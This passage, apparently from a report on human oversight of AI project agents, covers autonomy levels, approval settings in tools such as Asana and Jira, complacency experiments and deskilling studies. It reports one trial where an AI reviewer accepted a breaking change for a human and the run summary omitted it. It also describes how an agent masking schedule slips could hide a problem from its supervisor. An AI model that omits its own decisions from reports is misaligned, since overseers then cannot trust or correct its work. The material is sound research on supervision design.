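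Two larger surveys of software developers give the rule mixed support. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI over the next one to three years, and coded the answers of 448 of them on a five-level scale. The median developer would accept only suggestions for design and planning, which included project management, but for coding would let AI produce work that took effect after approval. The planning result fits the rule, which places project planning in AI-assisted mode.

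The rule gives an agent less autonomy on harder tasks, but people may be most tempted to hand those over. When a task was one standard deviation more mentally demanding, the odds that a developer would let AI decide by default, with only an optional veto, were 20% higher.

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how much autonomy they already gave their agents in 11 activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Most of the remaining 70.3% is unexplained, so developers may still be adjusting to the complexity and risk of individual tasks. But two supervisors with the same kind of work will often choose different settings. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to report approving more of the agent's actions without close review. If the same is true of project managers, a rule that ignores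 how closely supervisors review their agents' actions will give the most autonomy to the agents that are reviewed least closely.

### Settings in real tools

Asana's help page *AI Teammates* describes permissions for each action, rather than a single autonomy mode, for the agents in its project software.

| What the agent may do | Actions |
|---|---|
| Alone | Create and edit tasks, change due dates, update tasks in bulk, add dependencies and milestones |
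| With approval | Delete a task it did not create, assign a task to someone who has no access to it, add or remove collaborators |
| Not at all | Send messages or status updates, create goals, remove a task from a project |

The approvals mostly protect data and access, not the schedule. In the replanning case from the previous section, this agent could move every due date without approval, which is roughly level 7. It would need approval, at level 5, to bring in a developer who had no access to the task. It could reassign the late component to someone who already had access, though it can't search the software's workload views and might not detect that the person was overloaded.

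In an interview published by the AI company Anthropic, Asana described its agents as "autonomous on execution" while "humans own the decisions". The permissions don't match that description, because under these settings the agent can choose a new release date, which is a decision. Supervisors can follow the agent's activity and interrupt it at any time, according to Asana's *Triggering AI Teammates*, but this check works only when they are watching.

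Jira, a widely used tool for tracking software work, comes closer to having modes. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* recommends three:

- For risky or irreversible work, the agent pauses until a person approves.
- For repeatable work with recoverable mistakes, the agent acts while a person monitors it.
- For low-risk, reversible work, people rely on logs and spot checks afterwards.

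A team can set up the first of these as an approval step, so that an item can't move forward until a named person signs off. Assigning work to an agent doesn't create this step by itself.

This rule handles the leaked meeting better than one based on complexity and risk because it includes reversibility. Nobody can take back a confidential transcript, so sending it would need approval however routine the meeting was. Atlassian's guide also warns that people approve without reading when a tool asks too often, and it advises teams to remove any approval step that has become a rubber stamp. When there is too much work to approve, a team can have Jira select a percentage of finished items for a person to audit. This advice is sensible, but the guide offers no evidence for it and no way to tell when an approval step has stopped working.

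Products also differ in who chooses the setting. With GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, administrators decide whether the agent may use a tool freely, must ask first, or may not use it at all. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* leaves the choice to each user and recommends approving risky functions by hand "until you're confident". But confidence may be a poor guide, since users can become more confident simply because they haven't noticed any faults.

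*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) gives the clearest account of the choice between asking before and asking after. It describes a smaller tool for building software from written specifications. Grabowski started with a single scale of autonomy but dropped it because the tool was delegating three different things. One switch now controls who reviews a draft specification, another whether an AI reviewer may accept certain breaking changes, and the third whether agents run the project by themselves. Together with two ways of starting a project, the switches give eighteen arrangements.

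When a person works through the tool's interface, they must approve any consequential change before the tool saves it. When agents run the project, the person reviews changes afterwards, and rejecting one means undoing whatever the agents built on it. Grabowski considered making the agents stop and ask earlier, but decided that the project would then move only as fast as the human answered. Reviewing afterwards is reasonable for code, which people can restore to an earlier version, but it would be a bad choice for client emails, which can't be unsent.

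Reviewing afterwards also requires a complete list of what to review. In one trial, agents built a number-guessing game without supervision, and an AI reviewer accepted a breaking change on the human's behalf. The end-of-run summary left this decision out, so a supervisor who read only the summary would have missed it. The decision was in the project's records, and a later check brought it up for review. Grabowski has since fixed the fault.

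### What an agent can do and what it may do

Assalaarachchi and colleagues define complexity partly by what the agent can do. As agents improve, more tasks will count as simple, and the rule will tend to move them towards guided mode. Yet a leaked transcript will do as much harm as before, and the supervisor will have no more time to read.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, proposed a way to avoid this, based on their work at the oil company ExxonMobil. They rate an agent on two five-point scales, one for what it can do (C1 to C5) and one for what the organisation allows it to do (A1 to A5). The capability rating caps the permission rating. Reviewers then lower the permission until they judge the risk acceptable, and if the risk is still too high at A1, the team has to redesign the system. Feng and colleagues had already treated autonomy as a choice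 independent of ability, and Zheng and colleagues added a procedure for making that choice.

They described two systems in use at the company. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could pursue the whole goal by itself (C4), but the company limits it to A3, where a person supervises it and approves consequential actions. The limit is there because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data. The second system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out tasks (C3), but the company only allows it to give advice (A2), because a wrong decision about equipment may be impossible to reverse once the equipment is down a well.

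Separating the two ratings means that a better model doesn't automatically get more freedom. It doesn't ensure that the people supervising the model pay attention. Zheng and colleagues nicknamed A3 "eyes on", but an organisation that assigns this level has only told someone to watch. Level A3 also allows actions without approval if people can reverse them or limit the damage, so it covers both level 5 and level 7 of the 1978 scale. Zheng and colleagues argued that a failure of the advisory system would be "a flawed recommendation that a human reviewer can catch". The engineers have 20,000 reports a year to deal with, or about 80 every working day, and the paper gives no figures on how many flawed recommendations they catch.

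## Why people check less after repeated success

Telling someone to monitor an automated system helps only if they keep checking it. NASA has collected reports of aviation incidents since the 1970s, and one of its categories is complacency, which it defined as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". These reports cover only flights where something went wrong, so they can't show whether automation that performs consistently makes people less watchful. Psychologists tested this in experiments in the early 1990s.

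### Four gauges and two other jobs

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation in two experiments. Each person used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, while software monitored four gauges for malfunctions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment, with 24 adults, in more detail.

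When the software caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the software fixed the problem within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. If the person didn't respond, the program corrected the fault after ten seconds, so a person who had missed it might never know. These missed malfunctions are close to what engineers call a silent fault, an error that triggers no alarm, failed test or other visible sign.

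The experimenters told all participants that the software would handle the gauges and that they should concentrate on the other two tasks. They also warned that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block, and the groups differed in how many of these the software caught.

| Group | Share the software caught | Failures left for the person in each block |
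|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 87.5% | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 56.25% | 7 |
| Variable reliability | Alternated between the two every ten minutes | 2 or 7 |

The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first block but did in all eleven later blocks. The variable group found more than 80% of the failures after the fourth block, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. According to the 1993 paper, the constant group was substantially worse after about 20 minutes.

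In the 1992 report, the gap between the constant group and the other group widened mainly because the other group improved, not because the constant group gradually declined. The constant group did find a smaller share of malfunctions than it had in practice, when both groups watched the gauges without help and found most of them.

"Repeated success" also poorly describes what the low-reliability subgroup saw. Over the first ten blocks, it had 70 failures to find, compared with 45 for the variable group and 20 for the high-reliability subgroup. If frequent failures kept people alert, the low-reliability subgroup should have done best. Yet Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two constant-reliability subgroups, although with so few participants they could have missed a modest one.

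Their explanation came from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. A person forms a view of a device when they first encounter it, and the view hardens if the device behaves the same way each time they use it. On this account, people stop looking because the automation is predictable, even if its performance is consistently mediocre. The missing feedback may also have contributed, because someone who overlooked most of the seven failures in a block had little reason to think there were more than they had noticed.

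Watching gauges for half an hour doesn't seem too hard in itself. In the other 1993 experiment, where the gauges were the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges from the edge of the screen to the centre to test whether their position explained the poor detection. Detection was still poor with constant reliability and better with variable reliability. Only six people worked in each condition, but the result suggests that a team can't restore checking just by putting the agent's output in the middle of the supervisor's screen.

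### A single failure after a clean run

Most supervisors of a useful agent would see far fewer than two failures every ten minutes. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. When people also had other tasks, fewer of them caught the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

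This design comes closer to testing how a clean record affects checking. But the people who faced a late failure had also been working for longer, and attention fades during almost any monotonous monitoring task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tiredness from that of growing confidence. The difference matters for a project supervisor because confidence in the agent, unlike tiredness, carries over to the next day.

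*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a robot-arm study in which participants practised for several hours with perfect automation, then did six trials in which it worked correctly. On the seventh, the automation used the wrong coordinates and guided the arm into a table. Wickens labelled the first six trials as the period in which complacency grows. The study measured the response to failure only once, at the end, so it can't show how quickly complacency grew or whether most of it was there by the second trial.

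### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual tasks that compete with it. In the simulation, the target drifted as soon as the operator neglected the joystick, while the automation usually handled the gauges without help. Skipping a check usually has no bad consequence, and each time it has none, the habit of skipping gets stronger. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that practice alone does not cure it.

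Wickens has a model of what draws a person's eyes to one part of a workspace, with four components:

chance of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Where people look depends on salience (how strongly something catches the eye), effort (the trouble of moving one's gaze there), expectancy (how likely they think it is that something will have happened) and value (how much the task matters). Suppose a supervisor could open the schedule behind an agent's email. The schedule is in another window, so it is less salient than chat messages that arrive with a sound and a red badge, and finding the right task takes effort. Each time the schedule turns out to be fine, expectancy drops a little, so the supervisor becomes less likely to look, even though the value of catching a mistake stays the same.

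A perfectly rational supervisor would also consider expectancy, value and effort, but salience is a poorer guide, because a red badge is little indication of how much a missed message would matter. The model therefore predicts the worst neglect where competing work draws attention and the agent's mistakes are hard to notice.

Another experiment in the 1992 report suggests how much people notice when nobody asks them to look for faults. Software took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time and occasionally made small errors, such as letting the target drift. Participants later reported half of these errors in the joystick task, 40% in the gauge task and a quarter in fuel management, the most complex of the three. Six people supervised each task and they reported from memory, so the ranking is tentative. But a project schedule is more like the fuel system than the joystick task,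 because many parts affect each other and a wrong value may not look wrong.

One result fits poorly with the attention account. If the constant group had moved its attention from the gauges to the joystick and the fuel tanks, it should have done better at those tasks than the variable group. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference, and Singh and colleagues found no sign of such a trade-off either. Extra attention to the manual tasks may not have improved performance measurably, or the samples may have been too small to show an improvement. Some of the attention may also not have gone to any task.

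### Drivers who supervise their cars

There is a larger body of evidence on partly automated cars, which steer and control their own speed but require the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with a total of 1,482 participants, about half of them on real roads and half in simulators.

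Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on. The difference was about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect, and there was no sign of publication bias. Drivers also spent slightly more time on other activities, such as texting, but that finding is much weaker. It came mainly from three simulator samples, was not significant on real roads, and showed signs of publication bias.

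Vasta and Biondi suggested that supervising a partly automated car bores drivers, who then look for something else to do. Their own results don't fit this very well, because overall they found no difference in mental workload between manual and partly automated driving. Drivers may instead look away simply because the car keeps going when they do.

The meta-analysis compares manual with automated driving, so it doesn't show whether people watch the road less the longer they use automation. In one of the individual studies, drivers' glances away from the road got longer over a 40-minute automated drive but not over a manual one. In two others, only drivers who already had experience with partial automation did more unrelated tasks while using it. These results suggest that people check less with experience, but people who choose to buy and use such cars may have been more trusting to begin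 with.

People may pay more attention to automation when they choose whether to use it. The evidence is a single study, in which drivers did fewer unrelated tasks when they could decide whether to use the automation than when researchers told them which mode to use. If the finding holds in offices, a supervisor whose company imposed an agent could be less attentive than one who asked for it.

### How much checking is enough

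None of these studies shows that people checked less than they should have, an objection Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised in 2000. Someone with three tasks can't watch a gauge continuously, and even a person who divided their attention perfectly would miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To establish complacency, researchers have to work out the best rate of checking and show that the person fell below it. Moray and Inagaki, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, warned that calling operators complacent blames them for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

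The same article, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, gives an example of how "complacency" is used to explain events afterward. In May 2015, a train nearly hit a team of railway workers near Doncaster in England. They had walked back along the open line safely earlier that day and assumed they could do it again after lunch. The whole team later agreed that complacency was a factor. They were probably right, since one safe walk is little evidence that the next will be safe. But investigators had assigned "complacency and over familiarity" to 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents they examined back to 2005, and Aerossurance cautioned that the term may have been a convenient label.

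For the invented software team, we can work out the best rate. With *p*, *d* and *L* standing as before for the chance of a fault, the share of faults that a check finds and the loss from a missed fault, and *k* for the cost of a check, checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *k*

and the break-even fault rate is *k* / (*d* × *L*). For a typical item, in minutes, this is 6 / (0.5 × 300), the 4% found earlier. A supervisor who knows that the true rate is 1% and checks nothing is behaving rationally.

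The same reasoning gives the best share of items to check. If the supervisor checks a share *c*, the average cost per item is

*c* × *k* + *p* × *L* × (1 − *c* × *d*) = *p* × *L* + *c* × (*k* − *p* × *d* × *L*)

This is a straight line in *c*. If the bracket at the end is positive, every check makes things worse and the best share to check is zero. If it is negative, the best share is 100%. For a stream of identical items, checking one in five is therefore never the best policy. Checking only some items makes sense if they differ in risk or cost, or if the supervisor also checks to learn how good the agent is.

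| Item | Cost of a check | Share of faults found | Loss from a missed fault | Break-even fault rate | Best choice at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical item | 6 minutes | 50% | 5 hours | 4% | Skip |
| Typical item, with a more skilled checker | 6 minutes | 90% | 5 hours | 2.2% | Skip |
| Client email | 6 minutes | 50% | 40 hours | 0.5% | Check |
| Typical item on a busy day | Worth 12 minutes | 50% | 5 hours | 8% | Skip |
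| Client email on a busy day | Worth 12 minutes | 50% | 40 hours | 1% | Either |

The last two rows show busy days, when other work is so pressing that each minute is worth twice as much as usual. On those days, checking a client email goes from clearly worthwhile to about as good as skipping the check, even though the agent and the stakes are the same.

People are likely to check less when they have other tasks, whether they are complacent or making the best use of their time. So the finding that people missed failures only when they had other tasks doesn't show whether Moray and Inagaki or the researchers who saw complacency were right.

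Two other results from the experiments are more telling, and both suggest that the constant group looked less than was worthwhile. The variable group found far more failures without doing measurably worse at its other work, so the constant group could probably have done the same. And people whose software missed seven malfunctions in every block had much more to gain from looking than people whose software missed two, yet they detected failures no better. Still, the experimenters never told participants how many seconds of a drifting target were as bad as one missed malfunction, so nobody can say exactly how often they should have looked.

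*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies values of this kind for a similar flight simulation. In earlier data analyzed with the model, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, as the complacency account would predict. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. If growing trust were the cause, it should have become less efficient. The paper concludes that complacency didn't explain the poor monitoring.

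This supports the cautious reading of the 1993 experiment, that people who supervise unvarying automation may watch it poorly from early on without necessarily getting worse. In the simulation, the best way to divide attention didn't depend on the automation's reliability, but for the software team, the fault rate determines whether a check is worth making at all.

### When a learning supervisor stops

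The calculation so far assumes that the supervisor knows the fault rate, but a new supervisor has to estimate it from experience. The example below uses invented figures to show how a run of items without faults could lead a reasonable person to stop checking.

Suppose the supervisor starts out expecting one item in ten to be faulty, but isn't very sure. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a Beta distribution, which has two numbers that work roughly like counts of faulty and clean items. Beta(1,9) is about as firm a belief as someone would have after seeing one faulty item and nine clean ones. The expected fault rate is the first number divided by the sum of both, or 1/10. Each clean item adds one to the second number, so after *n* clean items the supervisor expects a fault rate of

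1 / (10 + *n*)

Checking stops being worthwhile when this rate falls to the break-even level of 4% (1/25), which happens at *n* = 15. The agent produces 40 items a day, so the supervisor stops within the first day, after an hour and a half of checking. In general, the stopping point is *n* = *d* × *L* / *k* − 10.

| Loss from a missed fault | Break-even rate | Clean items before stopping | Time at 40 items a day | Chance of such a run if 1% of items are faulty |
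|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 4% | 15 | Less than a day | 93% |
| 50 hours | 0.4% | 240 | 6 days | 30% |

Supervisors stop checking sooner when they have competing work. If each minute of checking takes twice as much away from that work, the supervisor in the 5-hour case stops after only 3 items. Finding a fault has the opposite effect. It adds one to the numerator of the expected rate, which becomes 2 / (10 + *n*), where *n* counts all the items checked so far. In the 5-hour case, the supervisor then stops at the 40th item instead of the 15th. Each further fault adds another 25 checks, or 250 in the 50-hour case.

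The starting belief matters just as much. A supervisor who first expects one fault in 20 items, with a belief of Beta(1,19), stops checking after 5 clean items. One who trusts a vendor's figure of one in 100 never checks at all. Nobody could use this rule to predict when supervisors will stop checking without knowing what they believe when they first switch the agent on.

The rule is also a flawed guide for supervisors. It treats every uneventful check as a clean item, although checks miss half the faults. A supervisor who allowed for this would need about 32 uneventful checks before stopping in the 5-hour case and about 480 in the 50-hour case, roughly twice as many as the rule requires. Fifteen checks are also too few to detect a bad agent reliably. If one item in ten were faulty, the supervisor would still have a 46% chance of finding nothing in the first 15. If the supervisor then stopped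 checking, the team would lose 20 hours a day to missed faults. Checking every item would reduce the total to 14 hours, including the time spent checking.

The more serious flaw is that a supervisor who stops checking also stops learning how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose the vendor replaces the underlying model a month later and the fault rate rises from 1% to 10%. The supervisor's estimate stays at 4% because there are no new checks to update it. The supervisor will find out only from faults that come to light without a check, such as through a client's complaint. A better rule would count the information a check provides for later decisions as part of its value, and would continue some checks after the 15th item.

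Some kind of learning probably plays a part in complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simulated operator, based on the same principles as an artificial neural network, that reproduces several experimental findings, including the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability and the effect of occasionally handing control back to the person. Reproducing known findings is easier than predicting new ones, but the model shows that complacency can be explained without assuming that the operator is self-satisfied.

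The Beta calculation can't fully explain the results of the flight simulation. A person who was only learning a fault rate would have checked more often when the software missed seven malfunctions in each block than when it missed two.

### What this predicts for project agents

If supervisors learn from experience, they should check a smaller share of an agent's output the longer its work seems good. Researchers can partly test this by using logs of agent use to see whether experienced users approve more actions automatically. Checking should fall more slowly where mistakes do more harm. For example, the invented team's supervisor would be responding sensibly to the stakes by no longer opening reminders after a day but still reading client emails after a month. If checks of both fell at the same speed, the supervisor would probably be complacent about the emails.

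The flight simulation also suggests that supervisors will watch an agent with a steady fault rate less closely than one that has good and bad weeks, even if both have the same average rate. A team could test this by planting the same known faults in both agents' work.

Competing work is likely to reduce checking even when the agent hasn't changed. A supervisor who takes on a second team on Monday will probably check fewer items that day, before seeing any new evidence about the agent's quality. If time pressure was the only cause, checking should recover when the extra work ends. If it doesn't, the supervisor probably came to believe during the busy period that skipping checks does no harm.

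Checking should also rise after a visible failure and then fall again as clean items accumulate. On the figures above, finding one fault leads to 25 more checks of ordinary items, less than a day's output. The supervisor may not find more faults during that time, because looking more often doesn't make a fault easier to see. Only failures that someone notices can have this effect. If an agent double-booked a developer three weeks ago and nobody noticed, the supervisor will count those three weeks as part of the clean run.

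## How supervisors lose track of the work and the skill to do it

A supervisor who stops opening the schedule may miss a fault in today's plan. The supervisor also gradually loses track of the project, because looking at the schedule is how they keep up with it. If the agent breaks down a month later, someone has to take over with a month-old idea of where things stand, which leads to out-of-the-loop performance loss.

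Researchers usually explain the loss as a sequence:

1. The person looks at less information, because the machine no longer needs them to look.
2. They take in passively what they do see. They judge whether the machine's choice seems acceptable, without working out what they would have done.
3. Their picture of the system goes out of date.
4. When something breaks, they have to rebuild that picture before they can find the cause, so diagnosis takes longer.

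### Looking less and taking in less

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students run the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When valves leaked or jammed or sensors failed, the participants had to diagnose the fault and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had an automated aid that diagnosed the faults for them, and a fourth group worked without one. Each reading stayed hidden until a participant clicked on it, so the click log recorded exactly what each person checked.

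Over two hours with the aid, participants opened fewer and fewer of the readings that could help them check a diagnosis. They still opened about 93.5% of the readings they strictly needed, on average, and saved effort by skipping the rest. A project supervisor who saved effort in the same way would still open the late task before approving a reassignment, but would stop looking at the tasks around it.

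Towards the end, the aid gave one wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 people who had an aid, 18 followed it, although 13 of the 14 people without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading needed to show that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the participants who caught the error slowed down. Some of the 11 may have noticed the conflict and trusted the aid anyway, but the timing suggests that many did not take in what they were looking at. Manzey and colleagues compared this to "looking-but-not-seeing".

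Bainbridge warned of something similar in 1983. Plants often made operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. For the same reason, a record of which documents a supervisor opened is weaker evidence of checking than it seems, and those 11 people would have looked careful by that measure.

### A picture that goes out of date

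Bainbridge also explained why an operator can't simply look up the state of a plant at the moment of failure. Operators keep in mind mostly the predictions and decisions they have already made about the process, rather than raw readings, and they need these for their next actions. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators who controlled plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. When automation fails without warning, the person taking over has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

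Automation can also hide a developing problem by correcting for its effects. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot corrected with the rudder, so the pilot didn't know anything was wrong until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The jet then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

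A project agent could do the same with spare time in a schedule. Suppose a component slips by two days every week and the plan has eight spare days. The agent rearranges the other tasks around the delay for four weeks, and the release date on the supervisor's screen doesn't move. The date slips in the fifth week, and the supervisor starts investigating a problem that is already a month old. A supervisor who had rearranged the tasks by hand would probably have asked about the component in the first or second week.

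### Approving a choice and making one

The classic test of this explanation is an experiment that Endsley and Kiris (1995) described in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that draws on stored knowledge to recommend or make a choice. The experiment compared five levels of control:

| Level of control | Who decides |
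|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without help |
| Decision support | The person, with recommendations from the system |
| Consensual | The system, if the person agrees |
| Monitored | The system, unless the person vetoes the choice |
| Full automation | The system, with no say for the person |

The middle three correspond roughly to levels 4, 5 and 6 of the 1978 scale, so they include both the approval step and the veto found in today's agents.

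The expert system then failed, and people had to decide by themselves. They took longer after working under full automation than after working manually, and their times after intermediate levels of automation were in between. Situation awareness showed a similar pattern, but only one part of it suffered. According to the summary in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), passive observers understand a changing system less well but still know the low-level facts.

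Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost understanding because they had shifted from active to passive processing. People still kept track of the basic facts, whereas they should have lost track of those too if they had stopped paying attention. Similarly, a supervisor might know that the release is on Friday and that the payment component is at 80%, without realising that the two are incompatible.

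The explanation also applies to people who watch conscientiously, because someone who is only "on the loop" can pay full attention and still process information passively. This experiment therefore gives reason to worry about that role, which Masters and colleagues proposed for the human.

The experiment shows that poor awareness and slow decisions occurred together, but not that one caused the other. Taking people out of the decision might have caused both separately. A later experiment, also by Endsley, makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

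### When understanding and recovery come apart

Kaber and Endsley had 30 university students play a simple computer game in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of the screen. Players earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for those that got through. They could never eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. The experimenters compared ten ways of dividing the work between player and computer. Unlike the ten levels of 1978, these separated four functions: monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out.

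Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation cut out three times at random and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the game three times and asked the student what was happening, what it meant and what would come next.

Three of the ten arrangements show the problem. "Better" and "worse" are relative to other arrangements in the experiment.

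| Arrangement | Understanding of the game | Recovery after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The player chooses each box, and the computer helps to eliminate it | Worse | Better |
| The player queues up boxes, and the computer eliminates them | Worse | Worse |
| The computer chooses from options that both have generated, and eliminates the boxes | Better | Worse |

The players in the last row understood the game best but did not recover best, which suggests that poor understanding was not the main reason for slow recovery. Even under full automation, players understood the game better than when they played entirely by hand, which is the reverse of what Endsley and Kiris found.

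Kaber and Endsley suggested that players who had to choose their own strategy were too busy to take in the rest of the screen, but had time to look when the computer chose for them. They thought recovery was slow because players who lined up work in advance were thinking about future boxes and ignored what was happening at that moment, including the computer's failure. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, reached the same overall conclusion, that people recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the task themselves.

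Thirty people is a small sample for comparing ten arrangements, but other evidence also suggests that automation can free people to think. Bainbridge cited a 1981 study in which pilots reported planning less deeply with the autopilot on than off when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal. In emergencies involving the aircraft itself, they reported planning more with it on, perhaps because they no longer had to fly by hand.

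The game also probably makes automation look better than it would in a project. Its whole state was visible on one screen, so a player who had been daydreaming could catch up by looking carefully. Players didn't need to remember why a box was there or what they had promised to do about it. A project supervisor whose agent saves them ten hours a week could understand the project better if they spent some of that time reading about it, but they would be more like the players who queued up boxes if they spent all of it planning the next project.

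### Losing the skill itself

An out-of-date picture can be repaired in hours or days by catching up. Skill takes longer to lose and longer to get back.

Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which tend to be the routine ones, and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over is usually harder than normal work, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average. But operators maintain their skill by doing the routine work, and without that practice an experienced operator gradually becomes an inexperienced one.

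She distinguished two kinds of skill. The first is controlling a plant by hand. An experienced operator makes few, well-timed changes, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. An operator who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct, and then can't tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of their own adjustments. The second skill, which diagnosis depends on, is knowledge of how the process behaves. People recall this knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they acquire it mainly by trying things and seeing the results, for which classroom teaching is a poor replacement.

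The damage is therefore delayed. Bainbridge observed that many automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. A company that introduces a project agent today is in the same position. Its supervisors have been building schedules for years, so an early trial would be weak evidence of how their successors will cope. The most successful automation may also need the greatest investment in training, because its operators so rarely have to intervene.

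Some operators understood the risk to their skills. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual control.

The space-capsule experiment included a small test of skill loss. After two hours with the aids, all the participants went back to working by hand. They diagnosed faults as accurately as at the beginning, and faster. Only the group whose aid had also carried out the repairs and controlled the affected system showed any sign of loss. These participants kept the oxygen level in range slightly less well than before, while those who had kept doing this part by hand improved. Manzey and colleagues called the evidence weak. Two hours is hardly long enough to forget a skill, so the group may have lacked the practice the others got.

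### Endoscopists with and without AI

Medicine provides evidence from people doing their normal jobs. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

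*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviewed a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres then used AI in some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

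| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The counts come from Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. It was still significantly lower after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

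This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have changed. The patients before and after differed in sex and in how many were sedated. The later group had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference alone should have raised the detection rate. But there may have been other, unrecorded differences. Zhou also noted that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of their searching. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

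In the last row of the table, doctors in Poland using AI found adenomas less often than the same centres had without it a few months earlier. This is puzzling because a review of 44 randomised trials found that AI raises detection from 36.7% to 44.7% of examinations. The 3-point gap in Poland is small enough to be chance. If it is real, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been searching less carefully even with AI, which would be a harmful effect of automation.

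It is also doubtful that doctors with decades of experience lost a skill in three months. They may have got used to the software pointing things out and searched less actively when it was off. An earlier eye-tracking study, which Zhou also described, found that when people watched colonoscopy videos with the software on, their eyes moved over less of the picture. The later study's conclusion, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, was only that AI exposure "might reduce" unaided detection, "suggesting a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour". Its results can't distinguish a change in behaviour, which might disappear after a few weeks without AI, from a lost skill, which would need retraining.

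A larger and longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one centre for three years after the centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better over time, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal".

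Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the improvement in the second study could have come from ordinary experience and might have been larger without the software. Together, the studies make it hard to claim that a few months of using AI reliably damages an expert's skill. Doctors at both sites continued to do many examinations without AI, whereas a project supervisor whose agent builds every schedule gets no such practice.

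### Never learning the skill

The two colonoscopy studies concern people who already knew how to do the job. Mitchell and colleagues were especially worried about people who learn a task with AI and may never gain the knowledge needed to oversee it.

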